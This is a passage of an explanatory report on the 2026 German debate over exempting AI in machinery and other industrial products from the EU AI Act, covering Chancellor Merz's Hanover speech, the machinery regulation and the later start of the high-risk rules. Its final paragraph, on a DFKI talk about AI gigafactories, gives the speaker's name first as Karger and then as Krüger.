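In 2026, the German debate turned to the narrower question of whether the AI Act should cover AI in machines and other industrial products at all. In an April speech in Hanover, Chancellor Friedrich Merz took up the demand to remove industrial AI from the Act.

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules apply directly to machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices when AI has a safety function and the product needs an outside inspection. For cars and aircraft, the EU has to write similar requirements into their safety laws instead. Supporters of a change wanted AI in industrial products to be regulated through those products' safety laws too, so that manufacturers would go through one procedure instead of two. They could cite the EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027 and already covers safety components that learn and change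 their behaviour. The objection is that product safety law mainly protects people from injury and covers less about training data quality and human oversight. Granting one industry an exception also encourages others to ask for one.

Merz got at most part of what he wanted. The high-risk rules for AI inside regulated products remain in the Act but will start later. The dispute affects research mostly through contracts, since the exemption covers laboratory work either way.

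No comment by Karger on the dispute has turned up. Krüger spoke at the Hanover trade fair on 20 April about AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running AI. In its announcement of the talk, DFKI warns that Europe is at a turning point and needs substantial investment in AI infrastructure.
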